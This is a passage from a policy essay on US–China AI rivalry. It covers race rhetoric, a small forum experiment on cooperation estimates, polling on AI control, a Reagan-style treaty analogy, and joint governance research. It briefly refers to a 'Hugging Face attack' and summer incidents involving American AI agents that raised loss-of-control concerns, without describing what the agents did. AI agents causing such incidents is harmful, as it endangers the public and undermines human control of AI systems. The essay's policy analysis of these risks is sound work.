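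The remaining mechanism is that each side's talk of a race convinces the other that it must compete, as Rendall and colleagues fear could happen to China. The two sides do cite each other, as the reactions to Amodei's essay showed, but it is much harder to show that such statements changed anyone's plans. Chinese leaders also have other reasons to spend heavily on AI, including American chip controls and the success of Chinese companies.

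One experiment, described in the forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, addressed the question directly with 42 members of an online group. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. All then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The author thinks the scenario may have made cooperation seem more likely. The sample is far too small to rely on, and a person can expect cooperation without supporting it.

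### What might keep both threats in view

An incident that alarms both sides could make loss of control seem as concrete a threat as a foreign rival. The Hugging Face attack had some of this effect in Congress. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that most Americans want human control of AI, but the attack doesn't explain that result because the poll took place a month earlier. TIME reported in 2024 that 82 percent of Americans in an earlier poll by the same institute preferred slowing AI development.

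There is less sign that the attack alarmed Beijing. The agents in the summer's incidents were American, and China's minister of state security responded to the new American models by warning about hostile forces. An accident with a Chinese model might worry Chinese leaders more, but many Americans would probably take it as proof that China can't be trusted with AI. An incident is most likely to support a blended position if it damages both countries and neither can easily blame the other.

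A leader with a hawkish reputation could make limits on AI acceptable to people who distrust China, as Reagan made the INF Treaty acceptable to people who distrusted the Soviet Union. Trump has the reputation, but he has so far used it to argue against a slowdown. He also has less credibility on AI than Reagan had on missiles, since AP-NORC found that 31 percent of adults approve of how he handles it. Pollsters could easily test the idea by describing the same treaty to two groups of Republicans, telling one that Trump had signed it and the other that a Democratic president had. Support from Republican senators would be harder to predict, though they tend to follow Trump on foreign policy.

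Officials responsible for the shared risk could keep working on it after public attention moves elsewhere. The comparison of Biden's order with the commission's report gives this some support, because it suggests that people write about the dangers their institution exists to manage. Researchers have already kept up contact, and according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, joint research on AI governance has grown even though the two governments aren't coordinating regulation, standards or enforcement. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the American nonprofit Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced models.

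But researchers can't issue orders, and officials can lose their jobs. Rendall and colleagues note that most federal employees working on AI, including AI safety, were dismissed. Such jobs would be safer if Congress wrote them into law and funded them, or if another government relied on them, as China might rely on an office that ran the incident channel.
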